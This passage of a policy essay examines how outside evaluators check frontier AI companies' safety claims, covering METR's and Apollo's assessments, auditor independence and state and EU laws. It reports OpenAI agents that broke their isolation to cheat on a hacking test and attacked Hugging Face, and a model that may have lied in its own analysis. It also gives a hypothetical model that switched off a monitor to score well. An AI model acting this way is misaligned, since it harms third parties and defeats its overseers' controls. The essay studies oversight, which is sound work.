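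The missing details about bottlenecks are a particular problem because someone deciding whether to regulate AI research would want to check METR's conclusion about them, and can't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among METR's central conclusions that it observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build ever better successors, less than a year away.

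Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a description of what speeds up its research could help other developers speed up theirs. But a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason, and only METR can tell the difference. Brinsa quotes METR's view that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

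METR also had to trust Anthropic on some points. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so their benchmark scores came from the company. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The check would have tested a different claim, so dropping it doesn't undermine the estimate of 1.9, but it shows that Anthropic could still change the scope after the work had begun.

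Even with these limits, METR learned much more than it had from documents alone. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the same part of Anthropic's previous risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and its questions were too coarse. METR could criticise that argument but had much less data for making its own. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

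### The OpenAI pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced pilots with four organisations. OpenAI presented the pilots, which examine quite different things, as fulfilling an accord with the White House.

Apollo Research has the broadest task. A team of six is to spend four months checking four claims about subversion, covering training, tests, internal use and detection. Apollo plans one public report on the training claim and another on the other three.

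METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including any the company's own tests missed. It can examine checkpoints, training attempts and monitoring records from that run, and set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of the company's monitoring. Goodfire will publish some of its findings on the models' internals.

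Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is to spend six weeks from early December reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It published the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The team gets a handful of models with their raw chains of thought, some of the internal tests, many transcripts, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI approves each team member and pays for the computing, but doesn't pay Transluce. The team can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions.

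Transluce's access covers at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce may publish results only about released models. The public could therefore read a favourable account of a released model while Transluce has serious concerns about the one that OpenAI's staff are using. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still hear of those concerns, because it receives the complete findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to this committee.

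Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, and the pilots' critics agree. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

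OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both sides may be right, since OpenAI can give deep access to some tools and models and still give much less access overall than an employee has.

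### When an employee tells an evaluator something

Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule about conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that an early version of a model earned high scores in training by switching off a monitor. Apollo can't simply publish this. It has two ways to get it into the report:

- OpenAI formally attests that the statement is true. The company is then answerable for it, as the officer was for the signed statement about training runs.
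- Apollo establishes the fact independently, for instance by finding the attempts and their scores in the training data.

If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule's purpose is reasonable, since an engineer may misremember or know only part of the story, and a casual remark shouldn't become a published finding about the company without some confirmation. Attestation also keeps OpenAI from later dismissing the remark as one employee's opinion.

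But readers can infer less from a disclosed refusal than they might expect. OpenAI would have to decline if the engineer was wrong, and it might also decline if the engineer was right. Suppose half of such remarks are true, and OpenAI declines to attest to all the false ones and 60% of the true ones. After a refusal, the chance that the remark is true is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%, down from 50%. The refusal makes the remark less credible, although most people would probably read it as a sign that the company had something to hide. The rule would work better if OpenAI had to say whether it was declining because the statement was false or because it was confidential. People could then hold the company responsible for lying if it called a true statement false.

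OpenAI also limits whom Apollo can talk to by approving a list of employees in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem without OpenAI finding out would be unlikely to choose this route. NPR reports that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but they would first need to know whom to ask for. Von Arx argues that employees are valuable because they tell evaluators what they are missing.

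OpenAI controls attestation, so if Apollo wants to publish something the company would rather not confirm, it has to find the evidence itself. That requires wide access to records.

### Apollo's complaint and OpenAI's reply

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". According to EconoTimes, Apollo had already said the terms of the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

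Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports OpenAI's response. Mark Chen, who leads research at the company, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said the company was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decisions while discussions were ongoing. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told Axios that OpenAI had "walked the walk" on safety. Nightingale sided with Apollo, arguing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess the four claims.

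Outsiders can't tell what OpenAI intended, and its announcement fits both readings. In the text Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI promised "selected" models and training checkpoints for the "first stage" of the assessment, along with monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. Chen's phrase "initial access" fits a plan to start small and expand. But Apollo could equally expect the first stage to include everything on the list, which is much more than part of one model's training.

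If the access stays as Meinke describes it, Apollo could make little progress on most of its task. From one part of one model's training, Apollo might learn that training rewarded subversion, which would refute the first claim. If it found nothing, the rest of the training could still have rewarded subversion. Apollo would learn almost nothing about internal use. METR's pilot at OpenAI also covers a single training run, but its question is about that run, so its access is much better suited to the question. OpenAI could fix the mismatch by widening Apollo's access or, less usefully, by narrowing the claims to what Apollo can see.

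The talks were still under way on 5 December. Apollo Research had insisted on "meta-transparency", its term for the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. The dispute became public within three weeks of the announcement, whereas a company could have left METR's spring exercise without anyone outside hearing about it.

### Comparing the three cases

| | METR at four companies | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI pilots |
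|---|---|---|---|
| Claim or question | Could internal agents start a rogue deployment? | AI has sped up research, but not yet by a factor of 2 | Apollo: four claims about subversion. METR: misbehaviour in one training run. Transluce: quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access | Best internal models with raw chain of thought, and information from the companies | Private risk report, internal data and interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Selected models and records; Apollo can talk freely only to pre-approved staff |
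| Duration | A four-week window in February and March 2026 | Just over eleven weeks | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Staff | METR's own team, with one person inside Anthropic for three weeks | Equivalent of about 2.5 full-time | Apollo: six |
| Redaction right | Companies decide which of their non-public information appears, but can't veto the report | Anthropic can remove any non-public information; METR can say that it did | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information; Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect |
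| Result | Small rogue deployments plausible, highly robust ones not | Benchmark progress 1.9 times as fast as before (1.5 to 2.8) | None by early December 2026; Apollo and OpenAI in dispute over access |

Similar redaction rights can have very different effects. METR could support its broad conclusion about four companies without revealing any one company's methods. At Anthropic, the best evidence about the speed of research was also the information competitors would most want. Apollo's report on training may run into the same difficulty, because the details of a developer's training methods are among its most valuable secrets. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence behind its conclusions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

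Results are less useful when they arrive late. METR's report on the four companies appeared two months after the period it described. At Anthropic, METR published a week after it finished, but about 12 weeks after the company had made the claim. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made as much progress in those 12 weeks as it used to make in 24. GovAI therefore recommends that evaluators stay permanently and publish at least every quarter. Amodei's pledge of an ongoing arrangement comes closer to this than any of the three cases.

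## Keeping the verifier independent and its report complete

A verifier can have all the access it needs and still publish a misleading report. It may play down what it found because it wants the company to invite it back, or answer a narrower question than the one readers care about. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, the strong test caught 45 of the 50 violators, and only 0.5% of the companies that passed were violators. If the verifier explained away a third of those 45 findings, another 15 violators would get clean reports, and the share of violators among the companies that pass would rise to 2.1%, but readers could not tell because the clean reports would look the same as before.

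Outsiders can, however, often find out how much control the prover had over the check:

| What the prover controls | How this can mislead | What an outsider may notice | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and paying the verifier | The verifier softens its findings to keep the client | High fees, other business between the two, or a change of verifier after criticism | Someone else chooses or pays; a ban on other business |
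| Ending the arrangement | The verifier avoids findings that could cost it future access | An announced assessment that never leads to a report | A fixed term, and the right to explain publicly why it ended early |
| The tools | The prover's software or data miss something, by accident or on purpose | All the evidence came through the prover's systems | Repeating part of the work with other tools |
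| The scope | The problem lies outside the dates or systems examined | A scope much narrower than the claim | The verifier sets the scope, or lists what it left out |
| The wording | The conclusion sounds milder than the evidence | The prover had to approve the text, or the text has unexplained gaps | Redaction on narrow grounds only; a full version for the board or a regulator |

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

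Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron for its whole existence and kept staff permanently in Enron's Houston headquarters. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep Enron. Soon afterwards Enron complained about an Andersen specialist who had objected to some of its accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron work. Enron went bankrupt that December, after years of overstating its profits and keeping debts off its books.

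Enron misled its auditors on some points, so money doesn't fully explain the failed audit. The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was only about half a percent of the firm's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who ran the audit depended on Enron far more than the firm did. Rules about an auditor's income therefore need to cover individuals as well as the organisation.

In 2002 Congress created the PCAOB to inspect auditors' work. The law requires public companies to fund it, so an auditor it criticises can't cut off its funding. The same law banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and required the lead partner to step aside after five years, but the audited company still pays for the audit.

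There is some evidence that inspections improved audits. Several countries kept PCAOB inspectors out for years, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not. He found in 2016 that those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings announcements after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

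Many audits are still poor. In 46% of the audits the PCAOB examined in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from people it had hired from the PCAOB, and paid a $50 million fine in 2019.

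Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They also want standard terms for audits, so that a company can't shop around for an auditor who asks for less.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

No such body existed when OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate its agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

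METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of the inquiry. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had already published. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI let three investigators work in its offices and talk to nine of its researchers. It gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms.

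The visit was supposed to last two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to address gaps and open questions, and the number of transcripts it gave them rose from about 285 to 1,300. To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts and the board messages both came from OpenAI, but to hide some agents, a company would have had to remove them from both.

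METR took no fee, but OpenAI supplied the roughly $400,000 in computing credits the investigators used. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the credits paid for a model from the same family that took part in the attack. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was itself one of the attackers and made up about 5% of the agents involved. METR could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis, and found that Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Repeating some of the analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might have refused to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

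The investigation itself used up the credits, so they were not much like Enron's consulting fees. The greater risk is that a verifier that needs the prover to keep supplying computing power is in a weak position to challenge it. At METR's request, OpenAI raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute, and they could not have analysed so much in so little time without the increase.

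The scope probably limited the findings more than the credits did. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both fell outside the agreed dates. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that the outside assessment informed its analysis. METR had not seen that report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of the job, though a reader could easily take the mention as an endorsement.

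OpenAI also had some influence on the wording. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one, so they paraphrased others. METR stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. In a footnote, METR admitted that it relies on good relationships with companies and had worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The footnote is good evidence that a company's ability to end an arrangement can influence a report even if nobody makes a threat.

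### Senator Blumenthal's question

US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September, citing *The New York Times*, that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data on only a single week. He asked whether OpenAI had withheld any information from METR and Redwood or denied any of their requests. He also asked whether they had received data about an abandoned German website where other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. He requested answers by 24 September.

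Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also gives the period as 7 to 13 July, whereas METR gives 26 June to 13 July. The difference hardly matters, because nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

METR's report had already answered part of Blumenthal's question by listing the limits on the investigators' access. One was that they had no access to the main model involved, which OpenAI explained by saying that it had deactivated the model and put it out of its own researchers' reach. The report should also say whether both sides agreed on each limit at the start or the company refused access partway through, since a refusal partway through might mean that the verifier was close to finding something. A senator would then not have to write a letter to find out.

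### The dismissal of three researchers

A verifier also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated its protocols for sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI also cited a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

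Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the published accounts, only Korbak's case concerns METR.

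Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to help an investigator may still share something he shouldn't. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from talking. In the earlier whistleblower example, the chance that at least one of 100 employees would report a violation was 26%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance from 0.3% to 0.1%, the overall chance falls below 10%. OpenAI could limit this effect by telling its staff exactly what they may discuss with evaluators.

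### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Some evaluators had already tried to set minimum terms. On 18 September, six days after Altman promised "employee-like" access, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter. Its signatories, who according to Transluce's *Governance* page now number more than 200, want evaluators to have staff-level access and:

- The freedom to publish findings and evidence. A company could redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety.
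- A direct line to the company's board, with no executive filtering what the evaluators report.
- Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, for unflattering conclusions or reasonable choices of method. Their funding should also be secure enough to survive a bad report.
- Independence. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.

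The signatories also want each company to give access to several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. This would make it harder for a company to get a favourable report by choosing a lenient evaluator.

These terms are much stricter than those of the Hugging Face inquiry, in which OpenAI could redact anything non-public. They still leave a company some room to redact, because nearly everything about how it trains a model is arguably intellectual property. OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for limiting the quotations from its agents' reasoning. The protection from retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who talk to them, so it would not have helped Korbak. The letter also doesn't settle who should provide the secure funding.

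Since December 2025 the Forum has also had a more detailed standard, AEF-1, with a checklist for conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that it is full of loopholes. For example, one question on the checklist is whether evaluators simultaneously work for the company they are evaluating or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

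Bak-Coleman also notes that the standard does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its assessors in 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prohibit the arrangement. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Evaluators may also have an incentive to write lenient rules for themselves, and Transluce, another of OpenAI's assessors, founded and chairs the Forum.

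### Whether METR is independent enough

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing evaluation groups as too close to the leading companies. Much of the criticism has fallen on METR because companies have trusted it with some of the most important assessments. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

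In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) reports from METR's own disclosures that one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while helping to assess the company. He also objects to how evaluators are funded. Billionaires who invest in AI companies fund charities that in turn fund many of the groups evaluating those companies. Passing the money through a charity doesn't necessarily remove the investors' influence, and he asks whether anyone would accept such an arrangement for oil or tobacco.

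METR is also small for its task, with the equivalent of about two and a half people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. It was there by invitation, so Anthropic could simply decline to invite it again. A company that dislikes one of METR's conclusions can also point to METR's personal ties or size instead of answering the conclusion.

METR's main safeguard is that it takes no money from frontier AI companies, although it accepts free computing credits. It also discloses the terms of its assessments and whether redactions affected its conclusions. To judge a conflict of interest, its staff are supposed to ask whether publishing the full details would make a reasonable outsider trust the assessment materially less. By that test, someone negotiating for a job at Anthropic should probably not have been on the team. Disclosure let readers discount the report, but they would not have needed to if that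 person had been taken off the team.

METR's record is better than these ties might suggest. It called one of Anthropic's conclusions inadequately supported, and later published an estimate less reassuring than the company's wording, even though Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence. A captured auditor would probably have done neither. But this is one organisation's record under its current staff, and a system of checks shouldn't depend on the character of the people running it.

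Working on site may make it harder for verifiers to stay independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that embedded auditors get a desk, go to staff drinks and come to see the employees as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, calls this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Andersen had permanent staff on site at Enron in much the same way. But Chiodo says auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents are as useless to them as none. Rotating evaluators between companies, as auditing firms have to do with their lead partners, would keep that access while limiting the friendships.

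### Too few people to do the work

Many of these remedies need more auditors than there are. Chiodo argues that an audit team should match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. The people who understand these roles best have often worked for an AI company. Curi reports that the companies say the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees are well suited to evaluating models.

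A waiting period makes the shortage of evaluators worse. Suppose 300 people in the world could assess a frontier developer, and 200 of them have worked for one in the past two years. If those 200 had to wait two years after leaving before assessing any developer, 100 people would remain, enough for 16 teams of six people each, the number Apollo had at OpenAI. Banning them only from assessing their former employer would keep all 300 available, but a recent OpenAI employee who still owns OpenAI shares would have a financial interest in a bad report on Anthropic. It therefore makes sense to combine this narrower ban with a rule that evaluators sell any shares in AI companies.

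Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations pool their specialists or subcontract work they can't do themselves. They also propose graded certificates, so that someone qualified to check a company's information security need not also be an expert on model training. Governments may soon decide who qualifies, as California's would under a bill its legislature passed in August 2026. If demand for auditors grows faster than the supply of competent ones, companies may end up hiring auditors who can do little more than complete a checklist.

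AI can do some of the reading, but it also creates work. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR's AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. But they could not have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. Automated analysis can help a small team do more, provided the team has enough people to check it.

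### What an honest report should state

Readers can allow for most of these weaknesses if the verifier tells them enough. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government, recommends that evaluators explain why they designed a test, what it is supposed to measure and in which contexts the results apply. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to follow a standard structure that covers its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. For the earlier claim that a company's staff investigate every serious alarm within 24 hours, the verifier could put something like this on the first page:

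> Staff investigated 212 of 223 serious alarms within 24 hours, so the claim is false. We examined alarms from the main monitoring system for 1–31 March 2027, a month the company chose, and did not examine the second system. The company refused our request for the night shift's chat messages, citing privacy, so we cannot say why the other eleven alarms waited. It also redacted two passages about the monitor's settings, neither of which affects the finding. A charitable foundation paid for our work, and the company supplied $20,000 of computing credits. One of us worked at the company until 2025 and took no part in the interviews. This report expires on 30 September 2027, or on the day the company replaces its monitoring system, if that is earlier.

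The verifier should fill in every entry, even if only with "none". If a report doesn't mention refused requests, readers can't tell whether the company granted every request or stopped the verifier from mentioning refusals. The agreement should therefore guarantee, before work starts, that the verifier may publish these entries. OpenAI's agreement with METR gave this guarantee for the scope and terms.

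The scope entry should include who chose the limits. A company that picks the month to be examined can choose a quiet one or prepare for it, which it can't do if the verifier chooses a month that has already ended. The funding entry needs to cover free services, recent jobs and job offers as well as fees, since critics still questioned METR's ties when it took no fee from OpenAI or Anthropic.

An expiry date on a finding stops a company from advertising it after the facts have changed. The right date depends on the claim. A count of the chips a company owned on 1 March stays true but soon stops being useful, while a finding about how a model behaves may no longer hold after the next update. The verifier should therefore state an expiry date and list the changes that would end the finding's validity sooner, and the company should have to report those changes when they happen.

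## Requiring access, and acting when it is refused or a claim fails

Suppose the company with the eleven unanswered alarms won't let its verifier into the second monitoring system. The verifier can report the refusal, but whether anything else happens depends on why the company granted access in the first place. If it was keeping a voluntary pledge, it can refuse and accept the bad publicity. If a law required access, a regulator may be able to fine it. Under a treaty, other states can demand an inspection, though no court can force a government to admit the inspectors.

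### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document that calls for four layers of control over frontier models: a company's internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses them again, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord created no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

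The commitments had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed that by 31 December it would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. There is no date for finishing the audit.

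A company could therefore meet every deadline before its auditor has found anything. The auditor may start work before the company has written the standards to audit against, and the board committee may meet a month later with no audit report to read. If the company has promised only to aim for a meeting, it doesn't break that promise by failing to hold one. Neither Mascellino nor Stan mentions any rule on what the auditor may see, or on who settles the matter if the company refuses a request.

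When companies and evaluators disagree under voluntary arrangements, they have to settle the dispute themselves or argue in public, as Apollo and OpenAI did. A false public promise carries some legal risk, because the US Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, but the commission would first have to discover that the promise was false. Still, the accord's dates make it easier to check than the 2023 commitments were, since anyone can ask the six companies on 1 January to name their auditors.

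### Laws that require a statement

California's SB 53 (2025) applies mainly to large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these matters, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue.

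The law gives nobody a right to inspect anything. A developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but could presumably answer that none were. The Attorney General has general powers to subpoena records, but needs some reason to open an investigation. If a company redacts a published document, it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years, so an investigator could at least request the original. But unless the company had handed over a hash of it in advance, the investigator couldn't be sure it was unchanged.

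A mid-2025 version of the bill included third-party assessments, according to the California Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law omits them. The committee lists the good-faith exception and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million among the last amendments.

Much of the evidence against a dishonest company would therefore have to come from its own staff. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If such an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the law does not list outside evaluators among those to whom employees can report, so it would not obviously have covered Korbak's communication with METR.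 The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that evaluators themselves have no protection from retaliation, and that the emergency office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend the general approach in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices, and requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. Singer and colleagues write that the approach also empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. This overstates what SB 53 does, because the law punishes false statements but gives the state no routine way to find them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's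 *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

Singer and colleagues themselves say that California needs more capacity for evaluating models, a plan for AI systems that improve themselves, and enough information about serious incidents. The attack on Hugging Face shows why the last of these is difficult. Most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack injured nobody. OpenAI's duty to report it would probably have depended on the remaining category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and thereby shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company makes that judgement first. (The people who worked on the Carnegie report know both sides of the problem: one of its writers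 has since joined Anthropic, another the California emergency office, and one of its advisers OpenAI.)

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, find only minor, though meaningful, differences between the act and California's law. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and can fine them up to $3 million for repeated violations. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, but neither state's law requires an audit.

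### Laws that also require access

Illinois will require outside audits. Its SB 315 passed the state's House by 110 votes to none, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in 2028. Cooley (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, explains that every large frontier developer will have to hire an independent third party each year to assess its internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law, including whether it followed its own framework. The law also sets requirements for the auditor's access (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. Officials may therefore be able to check evidence that the public can't see, which nobody outside Anthropic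 and METR could do with the redacted evidence on research speed.

The company still chooses its auditor, as Enron did, and an audit can't make up for a framework so vague that the company can't violate it. Cooley warns clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators". Helping regulators was presumably part of the legislature's aim. Cooley also advises clients to review the role of legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers confidential. If companies respond by putting less in writing or sending more of it through their lawyers, auditors will have less to examine.

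California has since begun to regulate verifiers. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 (2026) on 9 September. By January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. These organizations may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as no payment depends on the result. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. But SB 813 expressly doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. A developer might do so for protection in court, since the audit would be relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by its model.

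Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code. It can do this if the documents it has requested from the provider aren't enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if it is investigating a serious risk. The Commission has to give its reasons and a deadline. The office can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The EU appointed a panel of 60 experts in June, Stan reports, and a warning from this panel can trigger an evaluation. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The provider can appeal to the EU's courts. These powers have applied since August 2026, but they cover models on the EU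 market, so they probably don't apply to a model that an American company uses only internally.

The larger the fine, the lower the chance of detection needed to deter a developer. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would gain $100 million by hiding a dangerous test result. Under the deterrence condition given earlier, a $1 million fine deters it only if the chance of detection is above 99%. With the European maximum of $600 million, a chance of about 14% is enough. Damage to the company's reputation would add to its loss in both cases, and California could increase the total fine by counting several violations.

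A right of access also needs people to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about a proposed federal framework that would require a government evaluation before release. The evaluator could not block a release, and if it was too busy to meet its deadline, the developer could go ahead without a completed evaluation.

### Inspection by treaty

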